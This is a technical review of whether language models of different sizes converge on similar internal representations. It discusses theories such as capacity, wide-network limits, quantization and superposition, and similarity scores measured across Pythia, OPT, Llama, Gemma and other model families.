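The logarithm measures how much more often two events occur together than they would by chance. Its value is the same whether the events appear in pictures or in text, so learners trained on either reach the same inner products. The proof does not involve model size because it assumes that the learner can represent these values exactly.

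Size enters through what Huh and colleagues call the capacity hypothesis, which has three premises:

1. The training objective has a best representation.
2. With enough data, a larger model is likelier to be able to express that representation or something close to it.
3. Training finds it, or gets near it.

They conclude that larger models end up near the same point, while smaller models can't reach it and settle on different approximations.

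The second premise is plausible, but a larger model can also express more of the alternatives. Huh and colleagues themselves ask what would stop a billion-parameter model from learning an overly complicated and distinct representation. If a larger model can compute everything a smaller one can, it has at least as many ways to reach any given level of prediction error. In practice, though, larger models reach a lower error, which fewer functions achieve. The argument doesn't establish which effect is larger.

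"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" offers two more hypotheses for why larger models might converge. The first is that training favours simple solutions, and does so more strongly in bigger models. The paper cites work on the bias itself, but the argument depends on the bias strengthening with size. The second is that fewer representations can handle many tasks than can handle a few. This argument is somewhat weaker within a model family, because every size trains on the same text. The pressure to converge can grow with size only if larger models predict more of that text correctly.

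Huh and colleagues also expect alignment to have a ceiling, because two models can align only as far as the capacity of each allows. Within a family, the smaller model would therefore limit the alignment of every small–large pair. Their best language–vision pairs scored only 0.16 out of a possible 1 on mutual nearest neighbours, and they leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or real difference.

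### What good prediction leaves undetermined

The first premise of the capacity argument needs a correction, because the best representation is not unique. A language model computes the probability of the next token $y$ after a text $x$ from two vectors, the final hidden state $f(x)$ and an output vector $g(y)$ for the token:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{f(x)^\top g(y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{f(x)^\top g(y')}}$$

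A model's probabilities stay the same if we multiply every final hidden state $f(x)$ by an invertible matrix $A$ and every output vector $g(y)$ by the inverse of $A$'s transpose. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) restates a theorem that if two models of equal width assign identical probabilities everywhere, and their vectors span the whole space, then an invertible linear map turns one model's final hidden states into the other's. CKA can fail to detect this relationship. The theorem covers only the final hidden state, and identifiability of earlier layers remains an open problem.

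Real models' outputs never agree exactly, and Nielsen and colleagues prove that near agreement guarantees much less about their representations than exact agreement does. They construct two models whose hidden states form one cluster per token, around that token's output vector. The second model has the same clusters in a different order, so different tokens are neighbours. As the output vectors get longer, both models put nearly all their probability on the same token for a given input. The difference between their outputs approaches zero, but the two arrangements stay different. In a simulation, lengthening the vectors from 3 to 18 cut the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, from 0.89 to 0.0001. The average canonical correlation between the representations, which would be 1 for a perfect linear match, never exceeded 0.001.

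They saw something similar in image classifiers with two-dimensional representations. In one network the cluster for trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in a retrained copy it lay between automobiles and horses. The two had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but an average canonical correlation of only 0.55, so nearly equal loss doesn't guarantee similar representations. Their output probabilities also differed a lot, with a divergence of about 1.1, so this pair isn't an example of the more surprising case, in which representations differ despite near-identical outputs.

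If two models agree on the probabilities of unlikely tokens, this limits how much their representations can differ. Nielsen and colleagues define a distance $\epsilon$ between models that compares their log-probabilities, including very low ones, and prove that a measure of representational dissimilarity is at most $2M\epsilon$, where $M$ is the width of the representation. The bound is informative only if $\epsilon$ is below $1/(2M)$, which is about 0.001 at the width of Pythia-70M and 0.0001 at the width of Pythia-12B. Because this threshold falls as width grows, the bound gives no reason to expect wider language models to be more alike.

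One experiment favours convergence. Networks with hidden layers 16 to 256 units wide were trained to label points in a plane, with twenty seeds per width. Wider networks had closer outputs and more similar representations. The compared representations had two dimensions at every width, so width did not raise the similarity expected by chance. The task is very far from language modelling, but comparing networks of equal size is the clean design for testing convergence with size.

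Training can also determine aspects of a representation that the loss does not. Shi and colleagues analyse a linear autoencoder, a network that compresses an input with one matrix, $E$, and reconstructs it with another, $W$. For any invertible $V$, the pair $VE$ and $WV^{-1}$ reconstructs the input equally well. Gradient descent with infinitely small steps keeps $EE^\top-W^\top W$ at its initial value, so the starting weights determine how much the solution stretches each direction. Two runs then have a CKA below 1 with probability one, even with more training data. Adding weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removes this freedom in stretching and brings the CKA of the best solutions to 1. Their experiments confirmed the main predictions in this model, but several predictions failed in trained networks outside the theorem's assumptions.

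Transformers are less free than linear autoencoders to change their hidden states without changing the function they compute. Murphy and Brostow (2026) point out in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* that transformer layers normalise the hidden state to a standard length before using it. A later matrix can undo a rotation applied before this step, but not a stretch that affects some directions more than others. The function a transformer computes therefore fixes the angles between its hidden states. These angles can still differ between two transformers, so normalisation makes CKA a more meaningful comparison without making the models converge.

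For each of 1,456 words, Murphy and Brostow found the direction in a model's hidden state that most increases its tendency to produce that word, and compared these directions across 23 language models from five families. In late layers, debiased CKA between models of different families averaged 0.78. This similarity rose by 0.05 for each tenfold increase in parameters within a family, mostly below about one billion parameters, and then levelled off. A plateau is consistent with the capacity argument, but if large models had all found the same solution, it should be close to 1. Differences in training data between the families could explain some of the gap.

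### Wide networks can approach a common limit

Theories of infinitely wide networks give a more precise reason for convergence. They predict that, as a layer gets wider, its units behave more like independent draws from a single distribution that doesn't depend on the random seed. An inner product between two hidden states sums contributions from all the units, so the random differences average out and all sufficiently wide networks have nearly the same table of inner products.

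Whether representations converge as models get wider depends on how the training settings change with width. Under the standard and neural-tangent parametrizations, the infinite-width limit is a network whose features don't change during training, which describes language models poorly. The maximal update parametrization (µP) scales initial weights and learning rates so that features continue to change at any width.

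In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) tested whether networks of practical width come close to the infinite-width limit under µP. They varied width, held depth and the number of attention heads fixed, and used the widest network as a stand-in for the infinite one. As width increased, the CKA between a network's hidden layers and those of the widest network rose toward 1. CKA also tends to rise by chance in wider networks, but predictions on individual test inputs, which don't have this problem, converged too.

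The width required depended on the task. A width of about 128 was enough for a simple image dataset, and about 512 was enough for ImageNet, which is harder. Transformers needed a width of about 4,000 for one pass through Wikitext-103, which has roughly 100 million tokens. Longer training also raised the required width. Networks of different widths matched early in training, and the narrow ones were the first to diverge as it continued.

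Some of the differences between narrow and wide networks are random, because each network's output varies with its seed and this variance is inversely proportional to width. Averaging the outputs of many narrow networks removes the variance, but Vyas and colleagues found that such averages still performed worse than one wide network. Narrow networks therefore also differ from wide ones systematically.

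Released families fall short of these conditions in several ways:

- Neither Pythia nor OPT uses µP.
- Depth and the number of heads usually change along with width.
- Only the two largest Pythia models are more than 4,000 entries wide, and all of them trained on about 3,000 times as many tokens as Wikitext-103 contains.

The last point probably matters most, since the width required grows with training. Vyas and colleagues make no claim about what happens when width and training time grow together, but their results suggest a test for Pythia's checkpoints. If the family is near a wide-network limit early in training, models of different widths should be most alike then and diverge later, starting with the narrowest.

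### Larger models may add rarer skills

A third argument doesn't need models to converge on anything. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that predicting text requires many separate skills or pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A model either has a quantum or lacks it. Models learn the most useful quanta first, and the $k$-th most useful one matters for a share of predictions proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$. If a model has learned the first $n$ quanta, the part of its loss that could still be removed comes from the rest:

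$$L_n-L_\infty\propto\sum_{k>n}k^{-(\alpha+1)}\approx\frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

If every quantum, or skill, takes up the same number of parameters, the number of quanta a model learns, $n$, is proportional to its size, and the loss falls as a power of size, as researchers observe. Each model's skills are then a subset of the next larger model's.

The model works on an artificial task built to fit it, with 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law. Larger networks learned more subtasks, roughly in order of frequency, and learned each one abruptly, while the average loss fell smoothly.

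Evidence from language models is weaker. Across the first six Pythia sizes, loss fell with an exponent of 0.083, which implies that the frequency of quanta falls as rank to the power −1.083. To check this, Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped those with similar gradients. The group sizes fell with an exponent of about −1.24, which they considered uncertain by 0.2 or more. Because they grouped tokens for only one model, this doesn't show that larger Pythia models have the same skills. Most tokens also improved at several sizes rather than one, so either most predictions draw on many quanta or learning is not discrete. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that scaling could instead change what networks learn entirely.

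*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares the quantization model with a "Domino" model, in which skills are learned one after another. The two models predict different rates of loss decrease during training, and the quantization model usually underestimates the rate. Nesting doesn't depend on this rate, only on common skills being learned before rare ones.

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the quantization model so that model size and the amount of distinct text both limit the number of skills a model can learn. Once text becomes the tighter limit, a larger model in a family gains few new skills, so the largest members become more alike.

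### How nesting alone raises similarity

The following numbers are an illustration and don't describe any real model. Suppose that the frequency of features is proportional to rank$^{-1.5}$, and that three models learn the top 100, 1,000 and 10,000 features. In each adjacent pair, the smaller model has 10% of the larger one's features. The share of the larger model's feature use that the smaller model covers is

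$$\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{n}k^{-1.5}}{\sum_{k=1}^{10n}k^{-1.5}}$$

Similarity weighted by use is 95% for the first pair and 98% for the second. It rises with size even though the share of features in common stays at 10% and the models represent the features they share identically. Both pairs have a size ratio of ten, so comparing pairs with the same ratio doesn't remove the effect.

The amount depends on how quickly frequencies fall. The exponents from Pythia are lower than 1.5, so rare features carry more of the total:

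| Frequency falls as rank to the power | Top 100 and top 1,000 | Top 1,000 and top 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 (illustration) | 95% | 98% |
| −1.24 (from the grouped tokens) | 85% | 92% |
| −1.083 (implied by Pythia's loss) | 76% | 83% |

Suppose also that each feature has its own direction in the hidden state, perpendicular to the others, with variance proportional to the feature's frequency. Each percentage is then the share of the larger model's variance that a linear map from the smaller model could predict. A linear map from the larger model could predict all of the smaller model's variance.

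CKA, by contrast, would exceed 0.998 for every pair in the table and have almost no room to rise, because it gives common features much more weight. If the CKA between two real models is well below 0.998, the main reason can't be features that the smaller model lacks, at least under these assumptions.

Comparing models of the same size trained from different seeds helps separate nesting from convergence. In the pure quantization model, two seeds learn the same features, so their similarity is perfect at every size and can't rise. If seeds disagree about the rarest features they learn, similarity can rise slightly with size. With the −1.5 exponent, the rarest tenth of learned features accounts for 0.4% of feature use in the smallest model and 0.04% in the largest, so a large rise would need another explanation.

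### Superposition makes narrow models noisier

The nesting example gives every feature its own perpendicular direction, but a hidden state with 512 entries has at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions. A model can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Reading off one feature then also picks up part of any other active feature whose direction overlaps with its own. This interference is tolerable if features are sparse, meaning that only a few are active at a time.

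*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) studied a small network that compresses many feature values into $m$ dimensions and reconstructs them. Under weak superposition, the network kept roughly the most frequent features and dropped the others, so the features kept at a smaller $m$ were roughly nested within those kept at a larger $m$. Under strong superposition, it represented all the features with overlapping directions. The average squared overlap fell in proportion to $1/m$. The loss did too, unless feature frequencies were very uneven. A typical overlap, about $1/\sqrt{m}$, would be 0.044 at width 512 and 0.014 at width 5,120.

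"Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling" reports that the squared overlaps between output vectors for tokens in OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia models roughly follow $1/m$, where $m$ is the model's width. The paper takes this as evidence that language models are in strong superposition. All these models have more tokens than dimensions, so some overlap is unavoidable. The $1/m$ trend is less informative, because randomly chosen directions would also have an average squared overlap of $1/m$. Output vectors for tokens may also be a poor guide to the features in middle layers.

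If strong superposition holds there too, a small model has the large model's features in a noisier form. The noise would affect some features more than others. In the small network, about $m^2/2$ features got nearly perpendicular directions at width $m$, and the rest, mostly rare ones, overlapped more. $m^2/2$ is about 131,000 at width 512 and 13 million at width 5,120. Superposition also gives a reason to expect models of equal size trained from different seeds to become more alike as width grows. If two models store the same features in unrelated directions, interference disturbs their inner products in different ways, and the disturbance shrinks with width.

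Interference between features that share dimensions makes it harder to tell whether a narrow model lacks a feature. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two sparse features stored in one dimension. As the features become sparser, a decoder with a simple nonlinearity can recover both almost perfectly, while the best linear decoder leaves half of their variance unexplained. A linear map from a small model to a large one could therefore miss features that the small model has.

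### Predictions for scores, features and layers

| Theory | Similarity scores | Feature recurrence | Small model compared with large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity argument | Rise with size, including between seeds; the smaller model limits each pair | Highest between large models | An imperfect approximation to the same solution |
| Wide-network limit | Rise with width at fixed depth; fall later in training | High between wide models, though single units need not match | Same layer matches same layer when depth is equal |
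| Quantization model | Rise even at a fixed size ratio; stay near the maximum between seeds | The large model has the small one's features, but not the reverse | Coarser version, with rare features missing |
| Strong superposition | Rise with width, including between seeds | High in both directions, but rare features are hard to recover from narrow models | Coarser version, with rare features blurred |

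The last two rows both support the coarser-version account, but the small model's rare features are absent in one and only hard to read in the other. These cases could be hard to tell apart using dictionaries, since a dictionary trained on a narrow model may fail to find a feature that is present but faint.

None of the theories gives a reason to prefer the early-layers account or the stretched-computation account. The capacity argument is about which solution a model reaches, not the order of its steps, and the quantization model doesn't include which layers hold which skills. The wide-network results apply at fixed depth, where the two accounts make the same prediction. Liu and colleagues suggest that one part of the loss depends on width and another on depth, but they don't determine the form of the depth-dependent part.

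## Similarity scores across Pythia, OPT and other released families

All four theories predict that similarity scores rise with model size. Testing this within a released family would require scores for many pairs of models, a null baseline, and pairs with the same size ratio at different scales. No published study appears to have all three. The available evidence consists of heatmaps for a few Pythia models, scattered results for pairs within newer families, and more careful measurements of similarity between models from different families.

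### Pythia from 1B to 6.9B

Brown and colleagues made what they believed was the first such comparison for language models. They used the Pythia models trained on the deduplicated Pile, up to 6.9B. Their inputs were sequences of 1,024 tokens from the Pile, with documents packed end to end. For each sequence they recorded every token's hidden state after every layer, so one layer's table has 1,024 rows. They then computed debiased CKA between each layer of one model and each layer of another, and averaged the results over 1,000 sequences. (The appendix prints the CKA formula without the square root in its denominator. This is presumably a misprint, since a layer would then not score 1 against itself.)

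Debiasing should remove most of the inflation in similarity scores caused by width. But tokens from the same document are not independent inputs, and a packed sequence can contain several documents, so some of the similarity could come from both models separating tokens by document.

The results are heatmaps in which each cell shows the CKA of one pair of layers. The layers of Pythia-6.9B fall into three blocks: the first three layers, the final layer, and everything in between. CKA is relatively high within a block and low between blocks. The paper also says that similarity falls as the distance between two layers decreases. This must be a slip for "increases", because a layer's CKA with itself, at distance zero, is 1.

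The early layers of different models were highly similar. Brown and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that these layers all perform detokenization, which means combining awkwardly split tokens into useful units, such as recognising "birthday party" as a compound. The tokenizer that all Pythia models share may also contribute, and is a simpler explanation. A common word that appears thirty times in a sequence will have thirty similar hidden states in the early layers of any Pythia model, which raises CKA before the models have done much processing.

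The middle layers of the 1B and 1.4B models were also substantially similar to those of the 6.9B model. The block pattern continued across models, so a middle layer of one resembled many middle layers of the other. This is evidence that models in the family have similar representations across these sizes, but the similarity may be limited to the directions with the most variance. CKA depends mostly on those directions, and the paper describes no clipping of extreme values.

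These heatmaps can't show whether larger models are more alike. They cover six pairs of different models, three of which include the unusual 2.8B model. The other three pairs have size ratios of 1.5, 5.3 and 8.0, so no two have the same ratio. The paper's introduction mentions high early-layer similarity from 70M to 1B, but its heatmaps for models below 1B compare layers within a single model. The evidence for similarity between Pythia models therefore starts at 1B.

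### The Pythia-2.8B anomaly

The middle layers of Pythia-2.8B had low CKA with the 1B, 1.4B and 6.9B models. Its early block contained two layers instead of three, so it seems to diverge from the others near the start. Brown and colleagues found this surprising because prediction error and benchmark results improve steadily with size across the family.

In an appendix, Brown and colleagues suggest that the model's narrow attention heads are the cause. Pythia encodes word order by rotating a quarter of each head's entries, so the 2.8B model rotates only 20 entries per head, while the others rotate 32 or 64. They report no test of this, and none of the later studies discussed below tests it.

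The three smallest Pythia models have attention heads only 64 entries wide, with 16 of those entries used for word order. If narrow heads cause the anomaly, these models should also have low CKA with the 1B, 1.4B and 6.9B models, but the paper has no heatmaps for those pairs to check this.

Two other explanations are possible:

- **An accident of one training run.** The other released copies of the 2.8B model, from the full Pile and the v0 release, could test this. If every copy of the 2.8B model differs from its neighbours in size, the design is the likelier cause. If only the deduplicated copy does, the run is.
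- **A few dominant directions.** If some directions with very large variance differ in the 2.8B model, CKA could be low even though everything else matches. Clipping extreme values, or fitting a linear map between the models, would reveal this.

The most direct test of the head-width hypothesis would be to train a 2.8B model with 20 heads of width 128 instead of 32 heads of width 80, keeping the total width at 2,560.

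### OPT has no comparable scores

No published study appears to have compared the hidden states of different OPT sizes using CKA, SVCCA or nearest neighbours. Overlaps between OPT's output vectors shrink as the models get wider, but this was measured within each model, so it doesn't show whether two OPT models represent the same texts similarly. Any claim that larger OPT models resemble each other more is therefore an extrapolation from other families.

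OPT is a missed opportunity for studying how similarity changes with scale, because its model sizes are more evenly spaced than Pythia's. Researchers could compare 1.3B with 2.7B, 6.7B with 13B, and 30B with 66B, each pair roughly doubling in size. None of these pairs includes the irregular 350M model.

### Same-family pairs in newer families

Models from the same family usually have more similar representations than models from different families, but there is at least one striking exception. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) compared 23 models from eight families, ranging from 1B to 72B parameters. This gave 276 pairs, including each model paired with itself. They ran the models on 1,000 passages from WikiText, a collection of encyclopedia text, and recorded the last token's hidden state at every layer. Each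 pair's score was ordinary linear CKA averaged over all its layer pairs. A model paired with itself therefore scores below 1, because most of the layer pairs compare two different layers.

Pairs within a family tended to score higher than pairs from different families, but the lowest score of all, 0.106, was between Google's Gemma-3 4B and 12B models. Averaging over layers that don't correspond explains at most part of this, because the pair still scored lowest, at 0.288, when Potter and colleagues matched each layer with the most similar layer of the other model. Chance inflation can't explain the low score, because it raises ordinary CKA.

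The Llama models, by contrast, have a high similarity score, but it may be confounded. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) uses RSA to compare how models arrange emotions. Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B had a correlation of 0.919, the highest of any pair of instruction-tuned models. Three cross-family pairs of models below 4B averaged 0.825, and five pairs that included Gemma-3 1B averaged 0.575.

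The paper takes the Llama result as a sign that family identity persists across scales, but the two models may not have been trained independently. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), a study of how models give way when a user pushes back, notes that its Llama models at 1B, 3B and 8B share a parent model, so they may differ less than independently trained models would. If the pair that scored 0.919 also shares a parent, its similarity could be inherited, which would make it poor evidence that separate training runs converge.

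Llama-2 would provide a cleaner test because its 7B, 13B and 70B models have separate initial weights but the same training corpus and procedure. *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent* (2025) selected the family for this reason.

Two other studies found that Pythia models of different sizes strongly resemble each other, although neither compared hidden states directly. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) estimates how important each layer's attention heads are for reproducing memorised text. After adjusting for the number of layers, these profiles had an average similarity close to 0.9 among Pythia sizes and were less similar between most families.

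*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compares models by giving each one a single value per task and correlating the values across about 100 tasks. The size ratios below use non-embedding parameter counts for Pythia and nominal sizes for OLMo-2, a family from the Allen Institute for AI.

| Pair | Size ratio | Correlation across tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M and 1.4B | 4.0 | 0.87 |
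| Pythia-1.4B and 12B | 9.4 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-410M and 12B | 38 | 0.75 |
| OLMo-2 1B and 7B | 7 | 0.58 |
| OLMo-2 7B and 13B | 1.9 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-2 1B and 13B | 13 | 0.43 |

In both families, the correlation is lowest between the two models furthest apart in size. The correlation between models of adjacent sizes does not increase with scale in either family. OLMo-2 7B and 13B are much closer in size than 1B and 7B, yet their correlation is slightly lower. Correlations between families can be far weaker. The correlation between Pythia-1.4B and OLMo-2 13B was 0.085, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

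Family and later training can also affect the overall shape of the hidden states more than size does. *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) measures how closely the distances between a model's hidden states fit a tree. This measure varied more between families at the same size than between sizes within a family. On a set of coding problems, the mathematics and code versions of Qwen2.5-7B differed by 0.256, far more than any size step within a family. A comparison across sizes should therefore use only base models or models with the same later training. The measure describes one model at a time, so two models with the same value could still arrange their inputs differently.

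### Agreement between families as models grow

Murphy and Brostow provide the best estimate of how agreement between language models changes with size, but they only compare models from different families. Their 23 base models come from Pythia (160M to 12B), Qwen3 (0.6B to 14B), OLMo-2 (1B to 32B), Llama-3 (1B to 8B) and Gemma-3 (1B to 27B). They excluded pairs from the same family because those models share training text, tokenizers and training methods. That leaves 207 of the 253 possible pairs, none of them between two Pythia models.

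They also compared word-effect directions, the directions that most increase a model's tendency to produce each word, instead of plain hidden states. For a word $t$ at layer $\ell$, the direction is

$$v_t=J_\ell^\top u_t$$

where $u_t$ is the model's output vector for the word and $J_\ell$ is a matrix that estimates how a small change in the hidden state at layer $\ell$ changes the final hidden states at that position and later ones, averaged over many texts. A hidden state describes how the model has encoded a text, while word-effect directions describe how changes to that encoding affect the output. Two models agree if pairs of words that have similar directions in one also have similar directions in the other.

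Murphy and Brostow estimated the size trend with the regression

$$A_{ij}=a_{F(i)F(j)}+\gamma\,\frac{\log_{10}N_i+\log_{10}N_j}{2}+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the debiased CKA of models $i$ and $j$, $N_i$ and $N_j$ are their parameter counts, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the error. Each pair of families has its own constant $a$, so the slope $\gamma$ measures how similarity changes with size within a pair, for example from small Pythia and Qwen3 models to large ones. At 87% relative depth, $\gamma$ was 0.052, with a 95% interval from 0.022 to 0.087. This is the gain in CKA if both models become ten times larger, and the gain is half as large if only one does. With a constant slope, the gain across Pythia's whole range from 160M to 12B, a factor of 75, would be about 0.1.

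The trend levels off near one billion parameters. Only Pythia and Qwen3 have models below that size in this sample, so the steep part of the trend depends on a few small models from two families. The slope was slightly higher, at 0.068, when similarity was measured by mutual nearest neighbours. When Murphy and Brostow varied the size of one model at a time, its neighbour overlap with other families rose with size in all five families, including the three whose smallest model is 1B. The plateau may therefore apply more to the overall geometry than to local neighbourhoods.

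The trend is less certain for plain hidden states. Murphy and Brostow averaged each model's hidden states over text snippets ending in a given word and clipped extreme values. Neighbour overlap between families still rose with size, but the 95% interval for the slope, from 0.006 to 0.113, nearly includes zero.

Some of the agreement in word-effect directions comes directly from the output vectors. Shuffling the word labels cut the late-layer average from 0.78 to 0.002, but the output vectors alone scored 0.64. When Murphy and Brostow replaced the trained layers with random ones and kept the trained word vectors, the score was 0.57. The trained layers therefore add about 0.2 to the score, much less than the drop of 0.78 from shuffling suggests.

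Gemma-3 was again unusual, with late-layer scores of 0.66 to 0.71 at all sizes. It was also the only family in which some models' word-effect directions had outlier coordinates, which are single entries that have more than ten times the median variance and dominate one of the main directions. Similar outliers in the hidden states could explain Potter and colleagues' very low Gemma score, but they compared instruction-tuned versions, and nobody has tested this explanation.

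Pythia-2.8B, by contrast, doesn't stand out in this study. Murphy and Brostow name only Gemma-3 as an outlier, though the sizes and pair counts imply that they included Pythia-2.8B. This suggests that the anomaly concerns the geometry of the hidden states and not how the model uses them, but the evidence is weak because the paper doesn't examine the 2.8B model separately.

High similarity to models of other families sets only a loose lower bound on similarity within a family. CKA is the cosine of an angle, and these angles obey the triangle inequality. If two models both have a CKA of $s\ge 0.71$ with the same third model, their CKA with each other is at least $2s^2-1$. For $s=0.78$, this bound is only 0.22. Two large Pythia models could therefore both be similar to a Qwen3 model and still be less similar to each other than two small Pythia models are. The trend between families doesn't rule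 this out, though it would be surprising given the Pythia models' shared training data.

Shi and colleagues' comparisons with vision models have the same limitation, but they suggest that Pythia's trend is more robust than some others. With debiased CKA, the correlation between similarity and Pythia size stayed between 0.84 and 0.97 no matter how they selected layers and prepared the hidden states. For LLaMA-1, which had only three sizes, the correlation ranged from −0.38 to 1.00.

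### Broad agreement and local disagreement

Wu and Khosla (2026) asked in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* whether models' representations agree equally well for near and distant inputs. They compared 16 models, eight of which were encoders such as BERT, which read a text in both directions. The rest were two sizes of GPT-2 and six newer models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, the largest with 7 billion parameters. Wu and Khosla used 10,000 sentences from each of two web collections and represented each sentence by its average hidden state near the end of the model.

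Their overall score is ordinary RSA. To focus on local structure, they kept only pairs in which one sentence was among the other's $k$ nearest neighbours in at least one of the two models, then correlated the original dissimilarity ranks of those pairs. If $k$ is large enough to include every sentence, this local score equals ordinary RSA.

| Sentence pairs included | Average agreement |
|---|---|
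| 50 nearest neighbours | About 0.10 |
| 2,000 nearest neighbours | About 0.31 |
| All pairs | About 0.53 |

The score of 0.10 understates local agreement because selecting close pairs lowers the correlation. If two models are unrelated, a pair selected because it is close in one will usually be at an ordinary distance in the other, so small ranks in one model go with larger ranks in the other. For very small neighbourhoods and evenly spread ranks, the expected correlation between unrelated models is about −0.6, not zero, so 0.10 can be well above chance.

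Wu and Khosla also used gradual weights that favour pairs close together in both models. These weights don't create a negative correlation between unrelated models, and agreement was again much lower for nearby sentences, so the selection doesn't fully explain the gap. Part of the gap could still come from the narrow range of distances within a neighbourhood, where small differences can change the order.

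A low level of local agreement doesn't conflict with Gröger and colleagues' finding that local agreement rises with capability. Wu and Khosla compare near and distant inputs within the same pairs of models, while the trend compares pairs at different levels of capability. Suppose two small models score 0.05 locally and 0.52 overall, and two large models score 0.15 and 0.53. Local agreement is lower in both cases, but it has tripled while overall agreement has hardly changed. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

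The measures also differ in that Wu and Khosla's score depends on the order of distances within a neighbourhood, which mutual nearest neighbours ignores. Two models could increasingly agree on which ten sentences are closest to a given one and still rank those ten differently. This would fit You and colleagues' finding that larger models share more neighbours but the distances to them don't converge.

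The coarser-version account also predicts broad agreement with local disagreement between a small and a large model. But Wu and Khosla's averages mix many designs and training sets, and the paper doesn't report a trend with size within a family. Two models of equal size that make different fine distinctions would produce the same pattern as a large model and a small one that lacks its finer distinctions.

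### What a high score does not imply

A high similarity score doesn't mean that two models reason the same way or reach the same answer. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) tested 14 instruction-tuned models, with 1.5B to 14B parameters, on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. Average CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most four models solved and 0.830 on problems that at least ten solved. CKA was also higher when two models gave different answers (0.951) than when they gave the same answer (0.906).

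These exact scores deserve little weight because Usama and Chang used ordinary CKA with only 201 hard and 224 easy problems. With so few inputs, pure noise at a width of 2,048 would score about 0.9. Mutual nearest neighbours, which has a very low chance level here, also gave higher similarity on hard problems (0.645) than on easy ones (0.584). But the pattern was clear only in science and misconceptions. The difference was 0.007 for common sense, and in mathematics the models were more similar on easy problems. The result shows that higher similarity need not accompany success, but not that models are generally more alike when they fail.

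Usama and Chang also divided each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first predict whether the model's answer would be correct. CKA averaged 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They interpret this as the models reading the problem similarly but producing the answer differently. The size of the drop remains uncertain because 0.274 is hard to reconcile with other results. The same paper reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers in another comparison, and Murphy and Brostow found 0.76 for unclipped late-layer hidden states from different families.

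Untrained models scored higher than trained ones (0.864 against 0.612). Much of the untrained models' score could be due to chance, since noise with a width of 3,072 would score 0.79 on 800 inputs. But their neighbour overlap was also higher (0.592 against 0.435), and chance would produce only 0.006. Even with random weights, a transformer tends to give similar hidden states to texts with similar tokens. Shuffling the inputs removes this similarity as well as any produced by training, so a score above a shuffled baseline doesn't show that training made the models alike. Showing that requires a comparison with untrained models of the same design.

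Two models can also get a high similarity score when the sentences they read differ in meaning. Wu and Khosla compared one model's distances among the original sentences with the other model's distances from original to altered sentences. Changing "The president advised the doctor" to "The doctor advised the president" barely affected agreement, but adding or removing a negation reduced it from 0.43 to 0.18 on sentences of that kind. When both models read the same shuffled lists of made-up words, agreement was still 0.31. Much of an overall score can therefore come from which words or word forms a text contains.

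Similarity in early layers is an especially poor guide to what a model does in later ones. Brown and colleagues compared copies of one pretrained BERT model, each fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies performed almost equally well on the standard test, but some relied on the number of words the sentences shared and failed on examples where this shortcut gave the wrong answer. CKA distinguished these copies from the others only in the later layers. The strong early-layer similarity among Pythia models therefore doesn't rule out different strategies in later layers.

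Similarity scores have some relation to behaviour. Potter and colleagues estimated that correct guesses in a word-guessing game increased by about 66% from the least to the most similar pair of models. More similar pairs also did better in other cooperative games, and the overall relation held after they accounted for differences in performance and size. Similarity in the early layers had the strongest association, which they suggest could reflect a shared grounding in words and their meanings.

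## Training runs followed over time and repeated with new seeds

The comparisons between Pythia sizes described so far use one training run per size, so their scores are hard to interpret without knowing how much two runs of the same size differ. Suppose Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M have a CKA of 0.75. If two 70M runs score 0.95 with each other, and so do two 410M runs, the difference in size has changed the representations a lot. If same-size runs score only 0.77, nearly all of the dissimilarity between the 70M and 410M models comes from the seed.

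### Ten runs at each of five sizes

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is the best public resource for measuring this variation. It added the nine extra Pythia seeds at 14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M. With the original runs, there are ten models at each size, which give 45 pairs within a size and 100 pairs between any two sizes. Larger repeated runs exist but are not public. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten 7B models in the style of Llama-2 whose checkpoints remain unreleased.

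A new seed changes both the initial weights and the contents of the training batches. The training code shuffles documents before joining them into fixed-length sequences, so each seed produces different sequences. Two models of the same size trained with different seeds therefore see different batches, whereas the original 70M and 410M models saw identical ones. Researchers can remove this mismatch by also using different seeds when they compare sizes, for example seed 1 at 70M and seed 2 at 410M.

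Most runs of a given size end with similar accuracy. The exceptions are seeds 3 and 4 at 410M, whose training loss spiked and whose final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. A study with one run per size could include such a run and mistake its peculiarities for an effect of size. An unusual training run is one possible explanation for the low CKA between Pythia-2.8B and its neighbours. The 2.8B model's normal benchmark results are evidence against this explanation, but they are not decisive, because the two outliers' weight statistics began to deviate long before their accuracy dropped.

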